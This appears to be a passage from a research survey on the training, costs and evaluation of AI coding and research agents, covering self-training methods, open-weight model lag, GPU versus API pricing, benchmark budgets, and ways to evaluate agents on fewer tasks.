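The 30-billion-parameter agent scored 71.2%, close to the 74.2% that Han and colleagues list for Gemini 3 Pro. But guided search increased the time per task from 22.4 to 36.5 minutes and nearly doubled the number of commands. The best models have also improved a great deal since Gemini 3 Pro, and a newer small model, Qwen 3.8 27B, has reached 86.0% on the Vals AI leaderboard. A researcher who waited for that model would have had a better bug-fixing agent without training anything.

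### An agent that writes its own exercises

*Socratic-SWE* (Xiao, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) relied much less on a teacher. It used one model, Qwen3.5-9B, both to plant bugs in real projects and to fix them. After each round, Qwen3.6-27B read the rollouts and wrote notes on the smaller model's recurring mistakes. In a library for handling logins, for example, the smaller model tended to confuse parameters that were all strings but had different purposes. Qwen3.5-9B then used these notes to plant new bugs of the same kind.

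A planted bug counted only if the tests reliably failed with it and passed without it. The reward for a valid bug was cos(*g*, *G*), the cosine of the angle between *g* and *G*, where *g* is the change in the model's parameters that training on the bug would produce and *G* is the change that would most improve results on 100 separate validation tasks. A bug that is hard for irrelevant reasons, such as an obscure detail of one library, gets a low reward. The reward for fixing bugs gave partial credit for making some of the failing tests pass and for not breaking others.

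Qwen3.5-9B's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 42.6% to 46.2%, 48.4% and 50.4% over three rounds. Two more rounds raised it only to 52.0%, probably because the model had less left to learn from the fixed set of projects.

Xiao and colleagues also adapted several other self-training methods to bug fixing and gave each the same number of training tasks. One method rewarded the model for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts rather than for passing tests, and the model finished at 41.8%, no better than where it started. In another, a 397-billion-parameter model designed the tasks, and the trained model reached 45.8%. Reliable tests seem to have mattered more than having a large model design the tasks, although other teams might have adapted these methods better.

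### What the scores leave out

Neither headline score includes the cost of reaching it. The three rounds of Socratic-SWE took about 45 hours on eight A100 GPUs, or 360 GPU-hours. That comes to $720 at $2 per GPU-hour, the rate *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses for the newer H100. Another group would probably need a larger budget, because each round included about 96,000 bug-fixing rollouts in 7.8 hours, or 3.4 per second, which is very fast for work that takes many turns.

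Han and colleagues give no training cost for SWE-TRACE. If the teachers attempted each of the 60,000 tasks once and used as many tokens per attempt as the average rollout in Bjarnason and colleagues' study, they processed about 26 billion tokens. The real figure is probably higher, since the teachers proposed several actions at each step and some attempts failed.

Training tasks may also overlap with test tasks. SWE-bench Verified draws on well-known Python projects, and an agent that trained on other bugs in the same projects would already have learned their layout. Han and colleagues report no check for such overlap. They also tracked scores on SWE-bench Verified during reinforcement learning. If they used those scores to decide when to stop, the final result is somewhat too high. Xiao and colleagues avoided this second problem by using a separate set of validation tasks to guide training.

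Comparisons with rival agents are even less reliable, because they often use each developer's published score. Han and colleagues list DeepSWE, the retrained version of Qwen3-32B, at 42.2% in the R2E-Gym scaffold, but Bjarnason and colleagues measured 34.4% in the same scaffold. That 7.8-point difference is much larger than the lead of about 2 points that SWE-TRACE's 30-billion-parameter model had over its closest rivals.

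### Whether the skills carry over

A researcher who wants to study agents in general needs a model whose training also helps on tasks it did not practise. Socratic-SWE offers some evidence that training can do this. On SWE-Bench Pro, which has harder bugs, Qwen3.5-9B improved from 17.2% to 22.9%, a gain of 41 of the 731 tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, with a different scaffold called little-coder, it improved from 10.1% to 14.6%. The reported scores there are all multiples of 1/89, so this gain is only four tasks, although it is similar in percentage points. Both benchmarks use the command line, as the training did, so neither tests the model on unfamiliar tools.

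DeepSWE lost only 3 points when Bjarnason and colleagues moved it to their own minimal scaffold, so its training had not made it completely dependent on R2E-Gym. However, the task was still fixing bugs.

*ImproveAnyTask* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested specialisation instead. A Claude Opus 4.8 agent retrained Qwen3.5-4B for each of 13 benchmarks, with up to 24 hours on eight H20 GPUs per attempt. The agent diagnosed the small model's errors, chose a training method, generated data and tried again. It could use about 15% of each benchmark's tasks to guide its choices, and the final test used the rest.

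Starting from the version that Qwen had already trained to follow instructions, the scores on the three agent and tool-use benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 10.7% | 21.3% |
| TAU2-Bench (customer-service conversations with tools) | 36.7% | 44.9% |
| BFCL-V4 without web search (calling functions) | 66.7% | 78.3% |

These are large gains for a model of this size, but each row is for a different model trained only for that benchmark. The table doesn't show how the model trained for Terminal-Bench did on customer service. Specialising can also lower a model's score. On SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, the score fell from 49.8% to 47.8%, and Yao and colleagues suggest that unsuitable training data or forgetting may explain the drop. When they gave the same job to OpenAI's Codex agent, the retrained model did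 worse than the original on four of the 13 benchmarks.

There is less evidence about longer tasks. Han and colleagues found that SWE-TRACE helped most on bugs that took many tokens to fix, so training can improve long rollouts. But nearly all the tasks in SWE-bench Verified would take a person under four hours. A small model trained on such bugs may have learned little that would help with a project of several days.

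### How far behind open-weight models are

A researcher who can't train a small model well enough can use a large open-weight one instead. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag behind closed models in days. For each open-weight model, he found the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

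On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had since reached 368. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. These lags depend on the day they are calculated. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its parameters on November 4, and its lag grew to 93 days simply because 29 days had passed.

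Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index of general ability. In October 2026, a week before Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared, it estimated a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public data but eight to ten months on those with private data. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or not, so the longer figure may better predict how an open-weight model will do on a researcher's new tasks.

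On some agent benchmarks, though, the gap has almost disappeared. 字母榜's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, gives Moonshot's own scores for Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer set of command-line tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, Claude Opus 5.5 66.4% and GPT-6 Astra 58.2%. Artificial Analysis ran the test independently and measured 67% for Kimi.

An open-weight model that is months behind the frontier can still be capable enough for serious research. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates.

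### The hardware a leading open-weight model needs

Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but few groups can run it because all of its parameters have to be in memory. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a 3-trillion-parameter model made by further training Kimi K3. Moonshot gives 2.8 trillion parameters for Kimi K3, so the 3 trillion figure is probably rounded.

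An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, and servers typically hold eight of them. The estimates below use whole servers and leave at least a tenth of the memory free for the agents' histories:

| Bits per parameter | Memory for parameters | H100 GPUs | Rent at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (full precision) | 5.6 terabytes | 80 | $160 an hour |
| 8 | 2.8 terabytes | 40 | $80 an hour |
| 4 | 1.4 terabytes | 24 | $48 an hour |

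Even the cheapest option costs about $35,000 for 30 days. Long histories or many simultaneous agents would need more memory, and reducing the precision may make the model worse.

### Renting GPUs or paying for each token

Whether renting GPUs is worthwhile depends on how busy they are. Suppose a group rents *g* GPUs at *r* dollars per hour each, and a rollout through the API would cost *c* dollars. Renting is cheaper only if the group completes more than *gr*/*c* rollouts per hour.

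Kimi K3.1 Pro's API costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A rollout of 430,000 tokens, the average in Bjarnason and colleagues' study, would cost about $0.91 if 1.6% of the tokens were output, as in RECLAIM. But many providers charge much less for text they have recently processed, such as an agent's repeated history. If 94% of the input qualified for a 90% discount, the rollout would cost about $0.20. RECLAIM's bill for one of its models implies the 94%, but the 90% discount is an assumption.

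With 24 GPUs, renting therefore breaks even at about 53 rollouts per hour without the discount and 240 with it, or roughly 38,000 and 170,000 per month. Kapoor and colleagues' large comparison of agents used 21,730 rollouts, so the API would have been cheaper than a month's rent with or without the discount. Bjarnason and colleagues used 60,000, so renting for a month would have been cheaper only without the discount. A group that needs the GPUs for just a few days could break even with far fewer rollouts if it kept them busy and the servers could handle the load. Some groups will pay more to keep a copy of the model that doesn't change.

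### What it cost to run agents on a university cluster

For RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues at the University of Illinois asked agents to reproduce one result from each of 100 machine-learning papers. They ran three smaller open-weight models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and MiniMax-M2.7) on a publicly funded cluster and used Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.2 through its API. They left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost.

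DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 27 results, Muse Spark 23, Qwen 13 and MiniMax 10. DeepSeek, an open-weight model that ran on two GPUs, did at least as well as Muse Spark, the only closed model in the study, though a lead of four papers from single runs could be chance. DeepSeek reproduced 41% of the papers that came with code, data and a trained model, but only 12% of those without code. MiniMax ran at four bits per parameter, which may have lowered its score.

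The 396 runs that started cost $4,835, or about $12 each. GPU time for the papers' own experiments accounted for 78% of this, and tokens for the rest. Salunkhe and colleagues priced the three open-weight models' tokens at their developers' API rates and did not count the cost of the GPUs that ran those models, so the total is closer to the cost of using APIs throughout than to the full cost of self-hosting.

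The same figures show how fast a rented copy of each model would have to work to match its API price:

| Model | GPUs per copy | Token bill at API prices | GPU rental for the same money | Speed needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2 | $15 | 3.8 hours | 80,000 tokens per second |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 2 | $82 | 21 hours | 7,800 tokens per second |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1 | $237 | 118 hours | 1,200 tokens per second |

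These speeds include repeated history, which a well-configured server can mostly avoid processing again. Matching DeepSeek's API price with two GPUs would still be hard, because DeepSeek discounts repeated input by 98%. Qwen's speed looks much easier to reach, since RECLAIM lists no such discount for Qwen. Qwen, the smallest of the three models, is therefore the most worth hosting, even though it had the highest token bill.

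A model that is cheap per run can also be expensive per success. MiniMax cost $6 per run and DeepSeek $14, mostly because DeepSeek used more GPU time on experiments. But MiniMax succeeded so rarely that it cost $61 per reproduced result, compared with $50 for DeepSeek.

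## What does an agent experiment cost?

Most of an agent's API bill is for text the model has already read, because the scaffold resends the whole history at every step. A budget based on the length of the final transcript will therefore be far too small.

### The price of one rollout

Suppose that a rollout starts with a prompt of *s* tokens, containing the instructions, the tool descriptions and the task, and that each step adds *d* tokens to the history. The model reads *s* tokens at the first step, *s* + *d* at the second and *s* + (*n* − 1)*d* at the *n*th. Over *n* steps, it reads

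*ns* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens. With a 5,000-token prompt, 2,000 tokens added per step and 50 steps, the repeated prompt accounts for 250,000 tokens and the growing history for 2.45 million. The model reads 2.7 million tokens in all, although the text it reads at the last step is only 103,000 tokens long.

Kapoor and colleagues' Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) uses prices from September 2025, when Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10. At those prices, reading 2.7 million tokens cost $40.50 with Opus and $0.27 with Flash. Output tokens cost more than input tokens, but an agent writes much less than it reads. If the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens added at each step, a rollout has 25,000 output tokens.

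Prices for the best models have since fallen. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, gives $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, the best closed model. At full list prices, the example rollout costs:

| Model | Prices from | Input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | $40.50 | $1.88 | $42.38 |
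| Gemini 2.0 Flash | September 2025 | $0.27 | $0.01 | $0.28 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | $21.60 | $1.00 | $22.60 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | late 2026 | $5.40 | $0.25 | $5.65 |

Few researchers need to pay the full price for repeated history, because many providers discount text that they have recently processed and kept in a cache. In the example, 103,000 input tokens are new and the other 2,597,000 are repeats. Anthropic's *Claude Fable* page gives a 90% discount on cached input for Fable 5, the June 2026 model, which makes $1 per million tokens. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, lists $0.25 for Fable 5.1 and $0.20 for Fable 5.2. If every repeated token comes from the cache, the rollout costs:

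| Model | New input | Repeated input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (June 2026) | $1.03 | $2.60 | $1.25 | $4.88 |
| Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | $1.03 | $0.65 | $1.25 | $2.93 |
| Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | $0.82 | $0.52 | $1.00 | $2.34 |

Caching cuts the Fable 5.2 bill from $22.60 to $2.34, and the price of the example halved in five months. The 40% drop from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is close to the roughly 45% that Anthropic gives for heavily agentic work, according to BriefTea's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.1 with cheaper cached prompts*. These totals are slightly too low because they leave out what Anthropic charges to store text in the cache for five minutes or an hour.

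Caching also reduces the extra cost of long rollouts. Going from 50 steps to 100 raises input tokens from 2.7 million to 10.4 million, nearly four times as many, but with caching the Fable 5.2 bill rises only 2.4 times, from $2.34 to $5.66. The discount applies only while the beginning of the history stays the same. If a scaffold shortens old history to save tokens, everything after the first change is billed at full price. The discount is also lost if the cache expires during a long tool call.

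### From one rollout to an experiment

Comparing four models in two scaffolds on 100 tasks, with five repeats, takes 4,000 rollouts. At $2.34 each they cost $9,360, and at $22.60 each they cost $90,400. The tokens are only part of the bill, however. For *N* rollouts, a fuller estimate is

*N*(*c* + *j* + *g*)/(1 − *f*) + *B*.

Here *c* is the average cost of the agent's tokens, *j* is the cost of judging the result, and *g* is the cost of the computers the agent uses. *f* is the fraction of rollouts that researchers have to repeat because something spoiled them, and *B* is the cost of building the test.

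Judging an agent's work can cost more than producing it. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan et al., 2026) tested 16 research agents on 144 requests for long reports, such as a history of the temperance movement. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked each report for about 300 statements that it should contain, at a cost of $0.27 per report. Writing a report cost $1.81 with Claude Opus 5 and just over one cent with DeepSeek V4 Flash, so judging DeepSeek's reports cost about 22 times as much as writing them.

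The computers an agent uses add most to the cost of an experiment when the task is itself machine-learning research. MLE-bench, an OpenAI benchmark, gives an agent 24 hours on a GPU for each of 75 data-science competitions, or 1,800 GPU-hours for one run of the full benchmark. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the company's community blog, estimates the GPU cost at $2,700, about half of the $5,500 total with OpenAI's o1-preview. A cheaper model would not reduce the GPU cost. GPU time for experiments was also the largest cost in RECLAIM.

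Spoiled rollouts are harder to budget for because researchers may discover the fault only after paying for them. Kapoor and colleagues found that one of their customer-service scaffolds contained examples taken from the benchmark itself. They had already run it, at what they call a significant cost, and had to discard the results. Other faults make a rollout a poor measurement but not an obviously useless one. In three of their benchmarks, agents ran into obstacles such as a crashing browser or a missing file in about 40% of the tasks they failed.

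The cost of building a test is easy to miss because it often falls on someone else. Huang and colleagues published unusually complete accounts, which come to $3,309:

- $1,611 to build the tasks and the scoring statements, using Claude Opus 4.8
- $1,069 to produce the reports from all 16 agents
- $629 to judge them.

The accounts leave out discarded work. The team built maps of related Wikipedia articles for 240 topics and kept only 48. At the average cost of the kept maps, all 240 would have cost about $6,500, but the accounts include only about $1,300. The team also ran three of the agents on all 720 candidate requests, at an estimated cost of about $2,100, of which the accounts include $417.

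People are even more expensive. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, collected 71 attempts by human experts for RE-Bench, seven research-engineering tasks each with an eight-hour limit. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord uses one of METR's charts to estimate a rate of about $120 an hour for software engineers. If every expert had used the full eight hours at that rate, the human attempts would have cost about $68,000. Renting GPUs for an agent to attempt each task once costs $140 to $840, according to Hugging Face. Integrating an existing benchmark also takes labour. Kapoor and colleagues found that it took up to a week of one person's time before HAL.

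### What published experiments have cost

HAL gives the best public record of what agent experiments cost, because Kapoor and colleagues designed it to track spending. To run on HAL, a scaffold needs only one function that takes a task and returns an answer. HAL runs the scaffold on hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cuts the time for a benchmark from weeks to hours. It logs every model call by task and converts tokens to dollars using a price table that researchers can update. Its nine benchmarks cover web browsing, coding, scientific research and customer service.

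The 21,730 rollouts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. A run of ScienceAgentBench, the set of data-analysis tasks, cost $13 on average across the models, while a run of Online Mind2Web, in which agents carry out 300 tasks on live websites, averaged more than $450. The team estimated that running Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web would cost about $20,000, half as much as all the other rollouts combined, and left it out.

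The $40,000 also paid for only one run of each combination. Hugging Face calculates that eight runs of each, enough to measure reliability, would cost roughly $320,000 at unchanged prices.

These are some of the other published or estimated bills, with the age of their prices:

| Experiment | What it covers | Cost | Prices from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchGym | One agent, five research tasks, three runs each | $540–$1,260 | GPU rates of April 2026 |
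| GAIA, most expensive run in HAL | One agent, all questions | $2,829 | 2025 |
| DRBench Pro | Building the test, then 16 agents on 144 requests | $3,309 | 2026 |
| MLE-bench | One agent, 75 competitions | about $5,500 | API prices of 2024 |
| PaperBench | One agent, 20 papers | about $9,500 | API prices of 2025 |
| HAL | Nine models, nine benchmarks | about $40,000 | September 2025 |

In PaperBench, an agent has to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, with 12 hours on a GPU for each. With OpenAI's o1 as the agent's model, the API cost $400 per paper, or $8,000 in all. A second model, o3-mini, graded the attempts against 8,316 criteria for $66 per paper, or $1,320 in all. At the article's rate of $1.50 per GPU-hour, the 240 hours of GPU time would add $360. Grading with o1 instead would have cost about $16,600, about twice the agent's API cost.

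ResearchGym costs much less because its designers capped the budget. For each task, the agent must improve on the methods in published papers using $10 of API use and 12 to 24 hours on one small GPU. A full pass of three runs takes about 360 GPU-hours, or $540 at the same rate. The lower end of the range in the table therefore seems to cover only the GPU, and the API allowance could add as much as $150. The cap makes the cost predictable, but an agent that might have succeeded with $50 counts as a failure.

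The same rollouts would probably cost less now than the 2025 bills suggest. The $2,829 for GAIA, for instance, does not account for caching, and nobody can reprice it exactly without knowing how much of the input was repeated. Replacing the 2025 models with current ones would not necessarily save as much, because newer models can work for longer and may use more tokens.

### Paying more without getting more

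On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 in the scaffold Browser-Use completed 40% of the tasks for $1,577, or about $13 per completed task. GPT-5 in another scaffold, SeeAct, completed 42% for $171, or about $1.36 per completed task. The difference in accuracy is only six tasks and could be chance, but the ninefold difference in cost is too large to be explained that way. Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better in Browser-Use and OpenAI's models in SeeAct, so the cheaper scaffold would not have suited every model.

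The $2,829 run on GAIA was even worse value. It used OpenAI's o3 in a general-purpose scaffold and answered 28.5% of the questions correctly, while another agent answered 57.6% correctly for $1,686.

Paying for more reasoning also did not reliably improve accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues compared higher and lower effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. This is weaker evidence against reasoning than it sounds, because if effort had no effect, chance alone would make accuracy fall in nearly half of the comparisons, and ties would push the "equal or lower" count above half. The high setting also gave Claude models only 4,096 reasoning tokens. On MCPMark, by contrast, higher effort more than tripled GPT-5 mini's score. Researchers should therefore test the effect of effort on their own tasks before paying for it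 in every rollout.

The choice of scaffold can change an experiment's cost more than its success rate. Hugging Face reports that the Exgentic project spent $22,000 comparing agent configurations and found a 33-fold spread in cost on identical tasks, and it names the scaffold as a main cause. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Tokens per solved task differed by up to 40 times. With the same model, success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, or four tasks.

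The scaffolds wasted effort in different ways, whichever model they ran. Failures in OpenCode often involved idle loops and running out of time, while those in OpenHands often involved faulty checking or reaching the turn limit. The study used only 50 tasks, so it could easily have missed a real difference of several percentage points in success rate. A 40-fold difference in tokens may also be a much smaller difference in dollars, because the longest rollouts have the largest share of repeated history, which is billed at a discount.

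DRBench Pro has the most recent prices, from the summer of 2026. These are some of its agents, from most to least expensive:

| Agent | Cost for 144 reports | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 Deep Research | $306.75 | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $260.79 | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $186.72 | 47.8% |
| Qwen3.8 Max, research scaffold | $63.03 | 47.9% |
| Grok 4.5 | $32.75 | 51.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, research scaffold | $19.24 | 39.2% |
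| Qwen3.8 Max, built-in search | $12.58 | 36.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, research scaffold | $1.79 | 42.6% |

The best agent cost 146 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Flash and scored 14 points higher. Within that price range, price was a poor predictor of score. Grok 4.5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol at less than a fifth of the cost, and DeepSeek's smaller model beat its larger one at a tenth of the cost. The agents didn't all work under the same conditions, though. Those in the research scaffold searched a stored copy of Wikipedia, which the team had also used to build the scoring statements, while the others searched the live web.

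Spending more did sometimes raise scores. Qwen3.8 Max scored 11 points higher in the research scaffold than with its built-in search, at five times the cost, although the change of sources may explain part of the gain. Huang and colleagues also ran DeepSeek V4 Flash on a sample of 24 requests in a more elaborate scaffold, LangChain's Open Deep Research. Its score rose from 45.4% to 57.1%, close to Claude Opus 5's 58.7% on the same requests. The elaborate scaffold made about 25 times as many model calls. If the cost rose in proportion, a report would cost about 31 cents plus search fees, still far below Opus's $1.81. This estimate is rough because the two scaffolds count calls differently and most of the extra calls only summarised web pages.

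HAL contains similar exceptions. Specialised scaffolds usually cost more than the general-purpose one, but they were more accurate in 20 of 24 comparisons on two benchmarks. Agents that used more tokens tended to be more accurate on six of the nine benchmarks. Letting an agent do more work improved results more reliably than paying a higher price per token, though neither worked in every case.

### The case for reporting cost with accuracy

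Kapoor and others at Princeton argued in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) that a benchmark score means little without the cost of achieving it. One reason is that repeated attempts can raise an agent's score without any improvement in the model or the scaffold. For example, giving DeepSWE-preview five attempts at each bug instead of one costs five times as much and adds 18.5 points to its score, if a test can identify the successful attempt.

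On a leaderboard that shows only accuracy, gains from making more calls can therefore look like gains from a clever design. The Princeton team compared elaborate agents, including Reflexion, with simple baselines on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. One baseline just called the model again if its program failed the example tests. The simple agents were at least as accurate as the elaborate ones, for as little as a fiftieth of the cost. Reflexion did improve accuracy on HumanEval, but repeated calls alone could have achieved much the same gain.

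HAL plots accuracy against cost and marks the Pareto frontier. Normally, an agent is on the frontier if no other agent is at least as accurate for less money. HAL's frontier is stricter because an agent also has to beat every mixture of two other agents. If a researcher sends 30% of the tasks to one agent and 70% to another, the average cost and accuracy lie on a straight line between the two. The most expensive run was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it in seven, and GPT-5 and o4-mini at low effort were on it in four each.

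A very cheap agent can be on the cost-accuracy frontier without being good enough to use, because no other agent costs as little. Hugging Face notes that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks on the original version of one customer-service benchmark. HAL's frontier starts from zero accuracy at zero cost, which would be far too low a starting point for such a benchmark.

Dollar costs also go out of date. The price of o3 fell by 80% after its release, and a chart drawn before the cut would have ranked it badly. Kapoor and colleagues therefore report tokens as well. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks by tokens, compared with one by dollars. Total tokens aren't enough to recalculate a bill, since new input, repeated input and output all have different prices. If a paper reports the three counts separately, readers can work out what its experiment would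 cost at later prices.

Cost matters less when researchers want to know what a model can do at its best. The most economical agent is of little use for testing whether an agent can break into a bank, because an attacker may be willing to pay more. Even then, the cost shows how many attackers could afford the attack.

### Why old abilities get cheaper and new ones cost more to test

In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) reports that the price of running a model that achieves a given score, such as GPT-4's score on PhD-level science questions, has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the test and the score. Yet testing the newest models thoroughly could cost millions of dollars a year. Cottier warns that the price decline may not continue at this rate. It may also be slower for agents, because any extra steps a cheaper model takes to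 finish a task offset part of the saving.

The two trends are compatible because the first follows one task over time, while the second follows whichever tasks are hard enough to test the newest model, and those keep getting longer. METR measures this with a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. It has reached 27 hours for the best public models on tasks with checkable answers.

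Suppose a model near its limit costs $10 to run on a task that takes a human two hours. Even at the slowest price decline in Cottier's range, the same task costs a ninth as much a year later, or $1.11. By then, however, testing the best model's limit takes a 20-hour task. If a model at its limit still costs $5 per hour of human work replaced, each attempt costs $100, ten times as much as the year before.

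The example assumes that this hourly cost stays constant, but Ord argues that it may be rising, using a METR chart of how each model's time horizon grows with the money spent. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 per hour on two-hour tasks, so a task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much, rising from about $10 to $240. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 per hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, more than the human engineers cost. The lowest hourly cost for each model ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 to $40 for o3, and it tended to be higher for models that could handle longer tasks.

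Ord calls this moderate evidence and lists several weaknesses. The chart covers few models, and METR estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from those of the expensive o1, so the true costs could be several times lower.

Ord's method probably adds another upward bias to his estimates of hourly cost. The chart's horizontal axis shows the most a model may spend on any one task. Raising that limit lets the model finish some tasks of four hours or more, which raises its estimated horizon. The limit must cover the longest of those tasks, but Ord divides it by the much shorter horizon. Estimates from the token counts of METR's individual runs are far lower. Successful attempts near a model's horizon cost around 3% of what a person would, with no clear rise from one model to the next. Longer tasks are therefore a better-supported reason for rising test costs than a rising cost per hour.

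Longer tasks also make the tests more expensive to build. METR's original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so METR had to develop longer ones as models improved. At $120 an hour, one human attempt at a 27-hour task would cost $3,240, more than the most expensive GAIA run in HAL. Estimating how long people would take, instead of timing them, saves money but makes the time horizon less certain. METR's November update relies partly on such estimates, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

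Some of the newer tasks have no automatic check. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful. A test like this still takes experts' time, no matter how cheap tokens become.

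## Can a cheaper experiment give the same answer?

A researcher who can't afford a full experiment can run fewer tasks, use a cheaper model, combine cheap and expensive models, or analyse rollouts someone else has paid for. Running fewer tasks often preserves the ranking of agents. Using a cheaper model is riskier, especially when testing a new method, because some methods that help one model hurt another.

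### Running fewer tasks

A task is of little use for comparing agents if nearly all of them solve it or nearly all of them fail it. In item response theory, the statistical theory behind many school exams, the information in one result is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success. This is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5, 0.21 when *p* is 0.3 or 0.7, and under 0.05 when *p* is 0.05. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) therefore keeps only tasks that 30% to 70% of past agents solved.

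On seven agent benchmarks, this filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, which makes a run 1.8 to 3.3 times cheaper if all tasks cost the same. Hugging Face puts the saving at 2 to 3.5 times. The true saving could be larger, because the filter removes the hardest tasks, and the maintainers of SWE-bench say most of an agent's cost comes from tasks it can't solve.

Ndzomga chose tasks for a short test using results from agents in some scaffolds, then ranked agents in a different scaffold. The short test and the full benchmark ranked these agents similarly, with an average correlation of 0.93, where 1 means the same order. The short test was less reliable for predicting scores. With the best selection method for each benchmark, it explained on average only 65% of the variation in full scores between agents in a new scaffold. On Online Mind2Web, its predictions were worse than guessing the average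 score for every agent.

Question-and-answer benchmarks can be shrunk far more than agent benchmarks. Hugging Face reports that HELM kept nearly the same ranking with 100 to 200 times less computation, and describes a method that estimates scores on a 14,000-question test from 100 questions with an error of about 2%. Agent benchmarks start with far fewer tasks, 45 to 307 in Ndzomga's data, so a hundredfold cut would leave three at most. The average correlation between agents' results on two tasks of the same benchmark was also low, between 0.03 and 0.30, so no small group of tasks can represent the rest. Each remaining task still requires a whole rollout, whose result depends partly on chance.

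The filter needs results from at least five to ten past agents, and preferably about 15. It also fails if few tasks are of medium difficulty. SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, had only four such tasks out of 65, and the correlation fell to 0.74. The results also go out of date, since a task that half of last year's agents solved may be easy for all the new agents.

In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) tested a way to save more by choosing tasks one at a time. After each result, the method updates its estimate of the agent's ability and picks the unused task whose difficulty is closest to that estimate. Using 25 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, it predicted an agent's full score with an average error of 3.2 percentage points, compared with 7.0 for the success rate on 25 random tasks. That is accurate enough to place an agent roughly on a leaderboard where scores run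 from 0.4% to 79.2%, but not to compare two agents a few points apart.

### How many tasks a decision needs

Often a researcher only wants to know which of two agents is better. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, used public results to check how early that decision could be made. The analysis revealed the results for a pair of agents in random order and gave a verdict only when the evidence was clear. A share of the tasks counted as enough if three conditions held:

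- At most 5% of verdicts in either direction contradicted the full benchmark.
- The tasks seen so far nearly always represented every task group, such as each software project.
- At most 25% of comparisons remained undecided.

The share varied enormously between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Any lead | Lead of more than 5 points | Lead of more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (simulated apps) | 15% | 15% | 15% |
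| tau-bench (customer service) | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | more than 95% | 55% | 35% |

On SWE-bench Lite, the main problem was telling apart agents with similar scores, since far fewer tasks were enough when only a large lead mattered. On SWE-bench Verified, the share of tasks needed stayed at 90% even then, so similar scores don't explain it. The requirement to represent every software project is a likelier cause, and a researcher who doesn't need that coverage could probably stop earlier. The tau-bench figures come from only four agents.

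Running the cheapest tasks first is a bad way to save money. On tau-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks accounted for only 11.5% of the cost but never properly covered the three kinds of customer service. This method missed the lead in four of the five cases where one agent led by more than 5 points on the full benchmark.

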